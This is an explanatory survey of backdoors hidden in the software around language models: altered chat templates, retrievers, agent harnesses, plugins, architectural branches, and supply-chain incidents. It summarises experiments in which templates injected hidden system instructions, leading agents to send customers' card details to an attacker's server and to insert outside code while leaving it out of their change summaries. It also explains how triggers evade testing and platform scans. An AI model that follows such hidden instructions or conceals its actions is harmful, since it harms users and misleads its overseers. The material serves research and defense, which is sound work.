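# Auditing conditional behavior in the non-model components of AI systems

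## What is conditional behavior in the software around an AI model?

An AI system consists of a model and the software around it. The model is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. The software collects a user's request, adds instructions and documents, converts all of this into the model's input format, carries out the actions the model's output calls for, and checks the result. A non-model component is any part of the system other than the main language model's weights. Conditional behavior differs from the normal case only when some condition holds, such as a certain phrase in the request, a date, a software version or a feature of the machine.

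Most conditional behavior is ordinary and useful. It becomes a security problem when someone plants it in a component and hides it from the user. The component can then pass review and work normally for months before the hidden behavior starts, while the model's weights stay as their developer released them. The component often comes from outside the company, because companies build AI systems largely from parts made by others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), software packages, prompt templates and training datasets among these parts. It also covers shared registries of skills and plugins, where one malicious entry can reach every deployment that installs new entries automatically.

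The software around a model can be large, which leaves many places for a condition. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding. An agent is a system in which a model works in a loop, choosing actions that software carries out. They call everything in an agent except the model the "harness" and divide it into seven subsystems: the loop itself, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and extensions. The smallest agent implements all of this in roughly 100 lines of Python, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of the code in the large systems serves purposes other than solving the user's task, such as safety, the user interface and support for extensions.

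### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to find the current refund policy and email it to a customer. The request goes first to the orchestration code, the program that calls the model, runs its tools and passes results between them. Before the model receives anything, this code can act differently depending on the user's account, the clock, the operating system, the installed versions or the settings. Real agents routinely do this. In the code that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Google's Gemini CLI sends each request through a chain of routing rules that choose which Gemini model answers. OpenCode, an open-source agent, chooses one of nine base prompts by checking whether the model's name contains certain text. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, includes some instructions only on certain operating systems.

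The assistant needs the policy document, so the orchestration code sends a query to a retriever, the component that picks documents for the model to read. A retriever is often a small neural network. It converts the query and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. The query's topic, wording or spelling can affect which documents are selected, and code around the retriever can add conditions on the user's access rights or a document's age. Some agents don't have such a component. None of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied searches code this way. They use text search and other fixed rules.

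The system now holds a list of messages containing the standing instructions, the employee's request and the retrieved policy. A language model takes a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), so the chat template, a small program that ships with the model, flattens the list. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, point out that the template runs on every call to the model and that most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditionals, loops and text operations. In GGUF, a widely used file format for open-weight models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. A normal template branches on who wrote each message and whether tools are available, but a template can just as easily branch on the words of the request.

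The model then processes the tokens and produces text, here a request to call the email tool with an address and a message. The request has no effect outside the system until the orchestration code parses it, applies its permission rules and runs the tool. The tool may be a local function, a plugin, a script from an agent skill (a package of written instructions and scripts that extends an agent), or an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that provides tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and it may run on somebody else's machine. Code at this step can branch on the recipient, the message, the files on the disk or the credentials it can access.

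A safety check can also depend on where commands run. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, skips its check for dangerous commands when they run inside an isolated container, unless that container can access the host machine's files. Plugins can affect more than a single tool call. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), as soon as a user enables a plugin for Anthropic's coding agent, the plugin can add executable programs, start background processes and replace the main session's system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions.

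The tool's result comes back as another message, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Before the employee sees a reply, many systems pass that answer through an output filter, which can block or rewrite it depending on its content, the user or the product.

### Trigger, payload and dormancy

Software security had terms for conditional behavior long before language models. *CWE-511*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers "logic bombs" and "time bombs", which are pieces of code meant to disrupt a product's legitimate operation once a certain time passes or a logical condition holds. The condition that switches the behavior on is the trigger, and what the component does after that is the payload. Until the trigger occurs, the behavior is dormant, meaning it is present in the system but shows no effect.

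A simple formula captures the idea. Let $f$ be the normal component, a function that turns an input $x$ into an output, and let $f'$ be the changed one. Then

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } x \in T \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the set of inputs that contain the trigger and $g$ is the behavior with the payload. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), a theoretical paper about backdoors in models, expresses the same thing as a yes/no test $V$, with $V(x) = 1$ marking $x$ as a trigger. $T$ is then simply the set of inputs that pass the test. The altered chat templates of Fogel and colleagues fit the formula exactly: on any conversation without the trigger, the changed template and the clean one produce identical text.

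The formula is only useful if $x$ includes everything the component can read, which is usually much more than the user's message. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) writes the trigger for a whole agent as a test on four things: the current input, the environment (such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents), the persistent memory, and the state of the harness. A tester who tries ten thousand different messages on one machine in one week varies the input but holds the other three nearly fixed. If the condition is a date in the following year, all of those tests fall outside $T$.

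The equality between $f'$ and $f$ also applies to the component's own output, not the model's final answer. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a clean system can give different answers to the same input. Comparing the text that two templates produce is therefore a much more precise test than comparing the model's answers.

Matsuoka stresses that a trigger is separate from the altered component it activates, and does nothing in a system that lacks that component. The person who plants the behavior need not be the person who sets it off. One message can write a rule into an agent's memory and another can activate it weeks later, without either looking alarming on its own. Clearing the current conversation or replacing the model would not remove the rule. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists models, skills, memory entries and workflows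 as places where behavior can stay dormant until a particular prompt, context or stage of tool use activates it.

### What triggers depend on

Input text is the most familiar basis for a trigger. In their paper on *ROSA*, a tool for finding backdoors in conventional programs, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) define a code-level backdoor as a hidden feature that a specific "key input value" activates. They illustrate this with a password check that has one extra comparison, which lets in anyone who types a certain fixed password. In an agent, the relevant text is much more than what the user types. Matsuoka's list of triggers includes combinations of technical terms, content from a web page, email or tool, and state that builds up over several turns of conversation. The attacker does not have to be present if the trigger is a phrase that users commonly write, because a user will eventually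 write it.

Another group of conditions depends on time or version. MITRE gives dates, counters and random number generators as typical triggers. If the trigger is a random number, the same request can produce normal behavior on one run and the payload on the next, which makes a user's report hard to reproduce. A version condition might check the release of a library, the agent or the model. Legitimate software contains many such checks, so a version check is not suspicious in itself. OpenCode, for example, chooses its prompt by model name.

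A trigger can also depend on the machine's operating system, its network, the credentials stored on it, or the tools and permissions the agent has there. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) analyzes the backdoor in xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include. The backdoor took effect only inside the server program that handles remote logins. A trigger can also depend on whether the machine is a testing environment. *Vetting the Security of Mobile Apps*, a 2019 guide from the US standards agency NIST, warns that malware increasingly detects the emulators that testers use and changes its behavior to escape notice.

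The last basis is the identity of the user or tester. The xz backdoor executed commands only for someone who held a particular private key, so an ordinary user or security tester without the key could not have set off that payload by logging in to an affected server. Identity conditions can also have harmless purposes. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code's prompt included certain numerical limits on answer length only in Anthropic's internal builds, as an experiment, while outside users got general guidance. These groups overlap. For example, an emulator is a feature of the machine, but it matters to an attacker because of who tends to use emulators.

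As xz illustrates, an attacker can shrink $T$ quickly by requiring several conditions at once. If two independent conditions each hold in one run out of a thousand, both hold in one run out of a million.

### Features, faults and backdoors

Behavior alone does not show why a condition exists, because an intended feature, an accidental fault and a deliberate backdoor can all produce the same $f'$.

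Some conditional behavior is intended, as with model routing, content filters and experiments on users. Mistral's coding agent, for example, can assign different prompt variants to different users to compare the variants, so two people with the same request may get different treatment. Other conditional behavior comes from faults. Microsoft notes in a 2026 post about detecting backdoors in language models that "benign failures" in a model or its pipeline can produce behavior that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. Kokkonis and colleagues mention debug access that a developer forgot to remove, which lets an outsider in just as effectively as a planted backdoor. A condition can also be missing where it should exist. OpenCode's description of its editing tool says the tool will return an error if the agent has not read a file before editing it, but Barbaste and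 colleagues found no code that tracks this.

The word "backdoor" is best reserved for conditional behavior that someone added on purpose and hid from the user. Neither the purpose nor the hiding is visible in $f'$. Testing can show that a component behaves differently on Tuesdays, but to decide whether that is a backdoor, an auditor also has to check the documentation, the history of changes to the code, who made them, and whether the payload does anything a user would want. For the same reason, counting suspicious branches doesn't give the number of attacks.

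### Comparison with backdoors in weights

Most research on AI backdoors concerns those in the weights, which an attacker creates by training a model on examples that pair a trigger with an unwanted response. Microsoft's post distinguishes these backdoors from tampering with the code that runs the model, which it treats as a malware problem with familiar tools. The distinction is fair but incomplete, because malware scanners don't usually look for a chat template that adds a sentence to a prompt.

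The main advantage of auditing software is that an auditor can, in principle, read the line of code that tests for the trigger, whereas model weights contain no such line. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, states that weights cannot be inspected directly the way source code can, and that there is no established procedure for certifying a downloaded checkpoint as free of backdoors.

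The first half of that statement now needs some qualification, because weights are not completely opaque. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a procedure that was fixed in advance and then applied to new trigger designs and to two model architectures not used in its development. It ranked the correct trigger first in all fourteen runs with ordinary backdoors, but missed some backdoors that had been adapted to resist it. Microsoft's scanner reconstructs likely triggers in open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. The second half of *Kerkoporta*'s statement stands, because recovering triggers that researchers planted is different from certifying that an unknown checkpoint has none.

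Weights and code also differ in how exactly an input must match the trigger. Microsoft found that a backdoor in weights often responds to partial or garbled versions of its trigger, and in some models even to a single token of it. With a text comparison in code, one wrong letter keeps the payload dormant. A tester who comes close to the trigger can therefore get a useful hint from a backdoor in weights but may learn nothing from one in code.

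Auditors can read software, but the code they read may not be the code that runs next month. A local file of weights stays the same until somebody replaces it, whereas developers update harness code frequently, and part of the harness's behavior may be defined outside the user's machine. For example, Codex refreshes the prompts for each model from a remote server, so OpenAI can change the agent's instructions without releasing a new version of the program. A remote MCP server can also change without its users seeing the change.

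Barbaste and colleagues measured how quickly this happens by comparing eight of the systems they studied in April and July 2026. They report that in April, every prompt that mentioned the version-control tool git included a rule against saving changes to a project's history without permission. By July, the prompt for Mistral's agent included instructions for saving changes instead of that rule, and the newest Codex prompts no longer mentioned the subject. These changes weren't malicious, but an accurate audit from April would have been wrong about an important permission by July. The difference between how the software and the model change is sharpest when an organization has downloaded the model and runs it itself, because a hosted model can also change behind its interface.

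### Where the line blurs

A retriever can fall on both sides of this comparison. It belongs to the software around the main model, but its behavior may come from its own learned weights, in which case auditing it involves the same difficulties as auditing a model. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a retriever that keeps almost all of an attacker's passages out of the results when a query has no errors, but lets them in when the query contains a grammatical mistake. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) considers a supplier who gives a victim a retriever with a hidden condition, which the victim then runs over their own documents. The documents need no alteration, so checking them would not expose the problem. *DisarmRAG* (2025) observes that safe file formats such as safetensors protect against executable code in a model file but not against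 logic in the weights.

Agent skills also blur the line between the model and the software around it. A skill can state a condition in plain English, such as an instruction to do one thing if the user mentions another. The main model applies the condition when it follows the instruction, so no program contains a corresponding branch. Anyone can read the instruction, but a tool that searches code for suspicious conditions will miss it. Checking that the file matches the published version does not help either if the published version is malicious.

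The hardest case to classify is a backdoor in a network's architecture, meaning its computational graph, the list of operations that data pass through and the connections between them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes these backdoors from those introduced through training data or changes to weights. An attacker can add a branch to the graph that contributes nothing on ordinary inputs but overrides the result when a certain pattern appears. Because the rule is in the graph, replacing the weights does not remove it. In an experiment cited in the survey, Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while a conventional weight backdoor worked less than 2% of the time.

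Under the definition at the start, architecture is a non-model component because it is not weights, though it is usually stored in the same file as them. As with software, a person can inspect the graph, but this is not easy. In a user study by the same group, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added sub-graph. The branch may also be missing from the source code. Childress and colleagues describe attacks in which a compromised compiler, the program that translates a model for particular hardware, inserts the branch during translation. Some of these backdoors do not strictly satisfy the formula, because even without the trigger they shift the network's outputs slightly, which a careful tester can measure.

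It is unclear how often this happens outside laboratories. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. Architectural backdoors are only one kind of issue in that total. Childress and colleagues add that no public analysis has shown that any of the flagged branches can be triggered, and they call the branches suspicious rather than confirmed.

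### Static and dynamic analysis

Auditors can look for a hidden condition in two basic ways. Static analysis examines code without running it. NIST describes it as an attempt to reason about all the behaviors that could arise, whatever the input or environment, so auditors use it to look for the test that defines $T$. Dynamic analysis runs the code, usually in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and records what it does. It can show a payload in action only if one of the tester's inputs falls inside $T$.

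MITRE's advice for logic bombs is to run the program under test, record which parts of the code executed, and closely read the parts that did not. This is sensible for orchestration code or a plugin. It is of little use for a retriever, where the same calculations run on every query and the condition is encoded in numerical values, or for a remote server whose code the auditor does not have.

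## How can a trigger change the output when the language model is unchanged?

A language model's output depends on its weights and on the text it receives. Let $M_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, and let $C$ be the software that turns a user's request $x$ into the model's input. Leaving aside random word choice, the answer is

$$y = M_\theta(C(x)).$$

Someone who cannot modify $\theta$ can still change $y$ by changing $C$. The best controlled evidence concerns two parts of $C$, the chat template and the retriever. An altered chat template can add instructions that nobody typed, and an altered retriever can replace useful documents with useless ones. In both cases the model processes the faulty input normally.

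### Why a model follows its chat template

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat model continues the sequence of tokens that the template produces. The model has no separate record of who wrote what. Only special markers that the template adds to the text show where the system's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies begin.

The template has to be a program because conversations differ in length and content. Even a legitimate template adds text that nobody in the conversation typed. In an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, a user asks for help finding shoes, and the template adds an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's reply. This leads the model to answer directly instead of reasoning first.

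The markers also determine how much weight the model gives to each piece of text. Developers train chat models to treat the system section as authoritative, since that is where a company puts its rules for the assistant. The model can't verify who wrote the text there, so a sentence inserted by the template has the same standing as the company's own rules. In the design that Fogel and colleagues tested, the added text comes before those rules.

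*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this ranking by placing the same hidden instruction in either the system or user section of prompts for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. On all five datasets, the model followed the instruction more often when it was in the system section.

Template backdoors differ from an older security problem with templates. In 2024, a researcher disclosed that a popular program for running GGUF models let a template execute arbitrary code on the user's computer. Restricting what templates can execute fixed that problem, but it doesn't stop a backdoor that only compares and inserts text, because every template has to be able to do both.

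An attacker also needs to get the altered template onto other people's machines, and can do this through the usual way of sharing open models. Model developers typically publish their weights at full precision, which takes a lot of memory to run. Volunteers then convert the weights to smaller GGUF files and publish those. As of April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates. Anyone who republishes a model can replace its template without changing the weights. In their experiments, the replacement added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

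### The four-way test

*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) recounts that the group first demonstrated the idea in July 2025 on a single model. The result could reasonably have been attributed to a quirk of that model. The group and colleagues at Fujitsu then tested eighteen open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They published this work as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* and later added experiments on agents.

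The trigger is an ordinary phrase, and adding any phrase to a question may change the answer a little. The altered template might also make answers worse when the trigger is absent. To separate these effects from the backdoor's, Fogel and colleagues ran every model with both the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. They used 500 factual questions in each of the four conditions and counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference answer. They turned off random word choice so that repeated runs would give the same output.

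For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct answers was:

| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean template | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| Altered template | 0.958 | 0.072 |

The backdoor's own effect is the change that the trigger causes under the altered template, minus the change it causes under the clean one:

$$(0.072 - 0.958) - (0.950 - 0.960) = -0.876.$$

Only the altered template and the trigger phrase together do serious harm. A tester who used the altered template with ordinary questions, or the trigger phrase with a clean copy of the model, would have found nothing unusual. The clean-template runs were still necessary because the trigger phrase alone raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 0.858 to 0.886, which the researchers could otherwise have mistaken for an effect of the template.

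Average accuracy across the eighteen models fell from 0.896 with the clean template and no trigger to 0.148 with the altered template and the trigger. In the other conditions, it changed by about 0.017 on average. The largest change in those conditions was 0.060, for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

The wrong answers were fluent and looked like right ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A user who already knew the capital would notice the error but would have little reason to ask.

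Individual models differed widely from these averages. Llama 3.1 70B answered 486 of the 500 questions correctly without the trigger and only one with it, while Alibaba's Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly with it. Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models had lower triggered accuracy. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully also do so when the instructions are hidden, though they note that their study doesn't establish the cause. If they are right, improving how well models follow instructions makes this problem worse, because the model treats the hidden text as a legitimate instruction.

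A second test measured whether the altered template could make models include a web address chosen by the attacker in their answers. No model did so unless both the trigger and the altered template were present. With both, the average success rate was about 90% when the address was plainly visible, 81% when it was hidden in the answer's formatting, and 67% when it was encoded. Results again varied widely between models. The smallest Llama model produced the visible address in only 39% of its answers, while several larger models did so every time. This test used 100 or 200 prompts per condition, fewer than the accuracy test.

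The program used to run the model made little difference. Repeating the tests on three models with four such programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang) gave triggered results within about 5% of each other on average. This is expected because each program runs the template first and passes the result to the model, so switching programs offers no protection.

### Agents with tools

A wrong answer does limited damage until someone acts on it. An agent can act on its own, so Fogel and colleagues also tested three models on two public benchmarks for agent security. AgentDojo gives an agent tasks in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel settings, and checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Agent Security Bench covers ten roles in areas such as finance and health care, and counts an attack as successful if the agent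 uses a tool the attacker has added.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded on each benchmark. For Agent Security Bench, it includes the rates without the trigger, because agents sometimes choose the attacker's tool anyway.

| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, clean template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
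|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.609 | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.830 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.689 | 0.172 | 0.150 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.158 |

On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the successes with the trigger. On Agent Security Bench, the figure for GPT-OSS-20B overstates the backdoor's effect because the model already chose the attacker's tool in about one run out of six. The backdoor roughly doubled that rate.

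Qwen3-8B looks much safer than the other two models, but the reasons are mostly not reassuring. It writes out long reasoning before it acts, which Fogel and colleagues examined in the AgentDojo runs where the attack failed. In about 46% of these runs, its reasoning covered only the user's task and not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it reached its length limit while still reasoning and never called a tool. In 15%, it tried to carry out the attack but got the destination account number wrong, so the benchmark recorded a failure. Counting these wrong-account attempts as successes would raise the attack success rate from 0.192 to about 0.31.

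The model rarely refused the hidden instruction outright, and in every successful attack it explicitly prioritized that instruction in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B also produced the attacker's visible web address in every triggered run of the earlier test. Fogel and colleagues conclude that its low rate of successful attacks is a side effect of how it reasons, not a safety feature. That seems right for the runs that hit the length limit or garbled the number. It is less clear for the 46% in which the model stayed on the user's task, since a robust agent should do that whatever the reason. The hidden text also differed somewhat between models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

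The benchmark also shows how hard it is to judge a component by an agent's performance. Without the trigger, the two templates give the model identical text, yet Qwen3-8B completed 58.2% of users' tasks with the clean template and 50.8% with the altered one. In the messaging tasks alone, the figures were 76.2% and 57.1%. The template can't have caused these differences, which Fogel and colleagues attribute to variation between runs and small numbers of tasks. A tester who had only the scores might have suspected the template for the wrong reason, or dismissed a real effect of the same size as noise.

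Two demonstrations used real agent software. In one, a web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. When the purchase reached a certain stage, the template's hidden instruction led the agent to send the customer's name, address and card details to a server the researchers controlled. The agent then completed the order, and the user saw a normal confirmation. In the other, a coding agent prepared a web application for release as requested, but also added a line that loaded outside code into every visitor's browser. The agent's summary of its changes did not mention the line.

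These demonstrations show that the attack can work from start to finish, but they include too few trials to estimate precisely how often it would. The shopping agent sent the card data in all four triggered trials, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. The coding agent had five triggered trials. The evidence that the backdoor stays dormant is stronger than the three and five untriggered trials suggest, because it comes mainly from the fact that the two templates produce the same text.

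### Why defenses and scans missed the hidden text

Both benchmarks come with defenses against prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in an email, web page or tool result take over an agent. These defenses generally mark such material as untrusted, or remind the model of its real task afterwards. They don't help against an altered template because it puts the hidden text in the system section, among the instructions the model is supposed to trust.

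The results match this explanation. AgentDojo's defense, which puts markers around outside material, had no measurable effect. On Agent Security Bench, a similar defense reduced the attack success rate for Mistral-8B from 0.830 to 0.787, and repeating the user's task after each tool result reduced it to 0.820. Only a defense that warns the model not to follow injected instructions made a large difference, reducing the rate to 0.362. But with this warning, the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks, even when there was no attack, so the attack success rate may have fallen because the agent was doing so little.

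Their designers built these defenses for a different attack, so it would be unfair to call them useless. A defense against template backdoors has to examine the template itself, for example by comparing it with the developer's original.

A template can also be used defensively. Fogel and colleagues wrote one that labels the user's text as untrusted, and combined it with a safety-oriented system prompt. The average refusal rate across seven models rose from about 61% to 73% on attempts to elicit harmful answers, and the models refused almost no harmless questions. This protects an operator from hostile users, but not from whoever wrote the template.

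To see whether a public platform would catch an altered template, the researchers uploaded several of their files to Hugging Face and removed them afterwards. The platform checks uploads for known malware, model files that run code when opened, and other dangerous contents. None of its scanners raised a warning, because none was designed to look for suspicious instructions in a template, which the platform treated as a harmless setting.

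Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later, the company replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system and that it planned no immediate changes but would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, a popular application for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. Both companies have a point, since a template that inserts text is working as designed, so there is no bug to fix. But their answers leave the checking to users, many of whom don't know that a model file contains a program.

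### Leaving the condition to the model

Two of the lead researchers on these experiments work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, but *BadTemplate* provides some independent evidence. Wang and colleagues, from a university in Chengdu, tested six open-weight models on five classification tasks, such as recognizing spam or sorting news by topic. In the most successful cases, the trigger led the model to give the attacker's chosen label every time. Hugging Face's checks missed these altered templates too.

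Unlike the template of Fogel and colleagues, theirs contains no test for the trigger. It adds to every prompt the same instruction to behave differently if the user's text contains the trigger. The template's output therefore differs from the clean template's on every request, and only the model's final answer depends on the trigger. An auditor who compared the two templates' output on any ordinary question would see the added instruction.

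The backdoor is less reliable because the model has to apply the condition. Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's label for almost 100% of triggered news articles but only 36% of triggered product reviews. Even the high success rates can overstate the backdoor's effect because some test items already belonged in the attacker's chosen category, so a 50% success rate on a task with two categories means the trigger had no effect.

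The added instruction can also reduce accuracy when the trigger is absent. One Mistral model's accuracy at recognizing ordinary spam messages fell from 77% to 52%, which is about as good as guessing, though Yi-34B's rose from 83% to 90%.

Wang and colleagues also tried three models available only through their providers' services, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Outsiders can't change these models' templates, so the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt instead. The success rate was at least 91% on every task. This supports the idea that more capable models are more likely to follow hidden instructions, but the experiment did not test the providers' own templates.

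### Retrievers that fail on cue

An altered retriever adds no instructions. It changes the documents the model receives, and a model with poor evidence gives poor answers.

Early work in this area required the attacker to plant documents too. In *Whispers in Grammars*, an earlier version of the study of grammatical mistakes as triggers, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) treated 10,000 of 21 million Wikipedia passages (0.048%) as the attacker's. They measured how often at least one of these passages appeared among the top five results. On questions from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, this happened for 1.5% of correctly written queries and 52% of queries with grammatical mistakes. On four other datasets, the figure for queries with mistakes ranged from 9% to 42%.

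The altered retriever found the right passage about as often as a clean one when queries were written correctly, but less often when they contained mistakes. The main comparison doesn't show how much of that decline the backdoor caused, because mistakes could make any retriever somewhat worse and the comparison has no results for a clean retriever on queries with mistakes. The template experiments included an equivalent condition as one of their four.

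Such an attack is limited because the attacker must plant documents. A hospital that searches only its own guidelines, or a company that indexes official manuals, may never let an outsider add one. *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026) presents an attack that avoids this requirement by altering only the retriever.

The study is about agentic search, in which a model searches repeatedly before it answers. Call the user's question $Q$, and let $h_{t-1}$ be everything the agent has written and found before round $t$. The agent $\pi$ produces some reasoning $r_t$ and a new search query $q_t$. The retriever then gives every document $d$ a score $s$ and returns the set $D_t$ of the $K$ documents with the highest scores:

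$$(r_t, q_t) = \pi(Q, h_{t-1}), \qquad D_t = \operatorname{TopK}_{d}\; s\big((Q, q_t),\, d\big).$$

The reasoning, the query and the documents all become part of the history $h_t$, and the agent decides whether to search again or answer.

The retriever influences later queries through this history. Suppose a user asks which of two photographers is older. The agent might search for the first one's date of birth, then the second one's. If the first search returns irrelevant pages, the agent has to reword its query, move on without the date, or guess. It still chooses its own queries, but it bases them on what the retriever has returned. In one recorded case with a similar question, the agent answered correctly after two searches. With the trigger added to the question, it searched three times and named the wrong person.

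The system in the study sends the user's original question to the retriever along with each new query. This helps the attacker because a trigger in the question is present in every round. If a system sent only the agent's own queries, the trigger could disappear as soon as the agent reworded the question, but the study doesn't test such a system.

### What the altered retrievers did

The researchers tested two retrievers with 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They scored the answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer.

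Without a trigger, the altered retrievers changed F1 by at most 1.92 points and sometimes improved it. With the same altered retriever, adding a trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. In a typical case on HotpotQA, F1 was 55.5 with the original retriever, 54.0 with the altered one and 25.6 with the altered one and a trigger. The losses were larger on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, probably because a model can often answer a trivia question from memory but has more trouble when it must connect facts from several documents.

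As in the 2024 study, the main experiment has no results for the original retriever with triggers added, so some of the decline could come from inserting a stray word into a question. A smaller test largely rules this out. The researchers ran 90 unmodified questions that already contained one of the trigger words through both the original and the altered retrievers. Since the questions were identical, only the retriever could explain a consistent difference. F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the altered retrievers. Ninety questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the effect is large in every combination of retriever and dataset.

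Ordinary users can therefore set off this backdoor by accident, though not often. The trigger word appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions, so a random sample of 100 questions has about a 45% chance of not containing it. A tester who looked only at the average score could miss the problem even with a very large sample. If 0.8% of questions lose about 16 points each, which is roughly the loss for one of the retrievers on TriviaQA, the overall score falls by only 0.13 points, far less than the harmless-looking changes of up to 1.92 points.

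The researchers also tested two other payloads. One made the retriever return a particular irrelevant article that was already in the collection. When the trigger was present, the article appeared among the top three results in every round of the search for at least 99.8% of questions, no matter how the agent changed its queries. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, even though the agent searched about one extra time per question.

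The other payload was meant to waste resources by making the altered retriever favor documents that tend to keep an agent searching. In the strongest version, the trigger increased the number of searches by 78% to 88% and the time to an answer by 80% to 126%, while F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. An operator might notice only a higher bill and slower service on certain questions, and might well blame the model.

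Unlike the altered templates of Fogel and colleagues, these retrievers are not completely dormant. The retriever with the favored article returned it at least once for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without the trigger, while the original retriever never did. This difference could alert an auditor, but the auditor would need the original retriever for comparison and would have to notice one odd article in a collection the size of Wikipedia.

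Further training did not remove the backdoor either. Victims sometimes continue training a downloaded retriever on their own clean data. The researchers tested this with 5 to 30 passes through 27,500 clean examples, in some runs after deleting the 30% of weights closest to zero. In the best results they report, triggered answers on HotpotQA still scored about 30 points lower than normal ones.

### From the laboratory to public files

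Researchers planted every backdoor in these experiments and chose the triggers, the payloads and usually the tasks, so the results show what an altered component can do but not how many altered components exist. The results also cover a limited range of systems. None of the eighteen models in the main template experiments is newer than 2025, and the retriever study used a single agent built on a model with 7 billion parameters. A stronger agent might detect and report that its search results are useless, but the template results suggest that a stronger model might also follow a hidden instruction more reliably.

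Attackers now use altered chat templates outside research. A November scan by Düzgün (2026), described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads, and the main campaign used an altered chat template. An earlier survey for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, found nothing malicious in the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026, and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". In February 2026, Fogel still described the prevalence of altered templates as an open question.

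## What have real supply-chain incidents looked like?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they obtain from others. In real incidents, unlike in the laboratory experiments, the attackers chose the trigger. Several used none, so their code ran as soon as someone installed the component or started the program that used it.

Harmful behavior can appear late because harmful code stays dormant until some condition holds, or because a publisher releases clean versions for months and then adds harmful code in an update. The two look much the same to users, who see a component that worked well begin to harm them. But an audit done while the component still works well could find the harmful code only in the first case, because in the second the publisher has not added it yet.

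The table sorts the main incidents by what the harmful code waited for.

| Pattern | Incident | Component | When the harmful code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in the code | xz Utils (2024) | Compression library | Inside the remote-login server, for the holder of a private key |
| Condition in the code | durabletask (2026) | Workflow library | When a program loaded it on Linux |
| Condition in the code | DevGating (2026) | Small developer utilities | When the program had already loaded a certain other library |
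| Harmful update | postmark-mcp (2025) | MCP server | On every email after the update |
| Harmful update | Cloned skills (2026) | Agent skills | After an update to skills that were harmless at first |
| Ran at once | LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026) | Python libraries | On installation |
| Ran at once | Claude Code extension (2026) | Editor extension for a coding agent | After the editor started |
| Ran at once | agent-framework (2026) | Orchestration code | Every time Python started |

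### The xz backdoor

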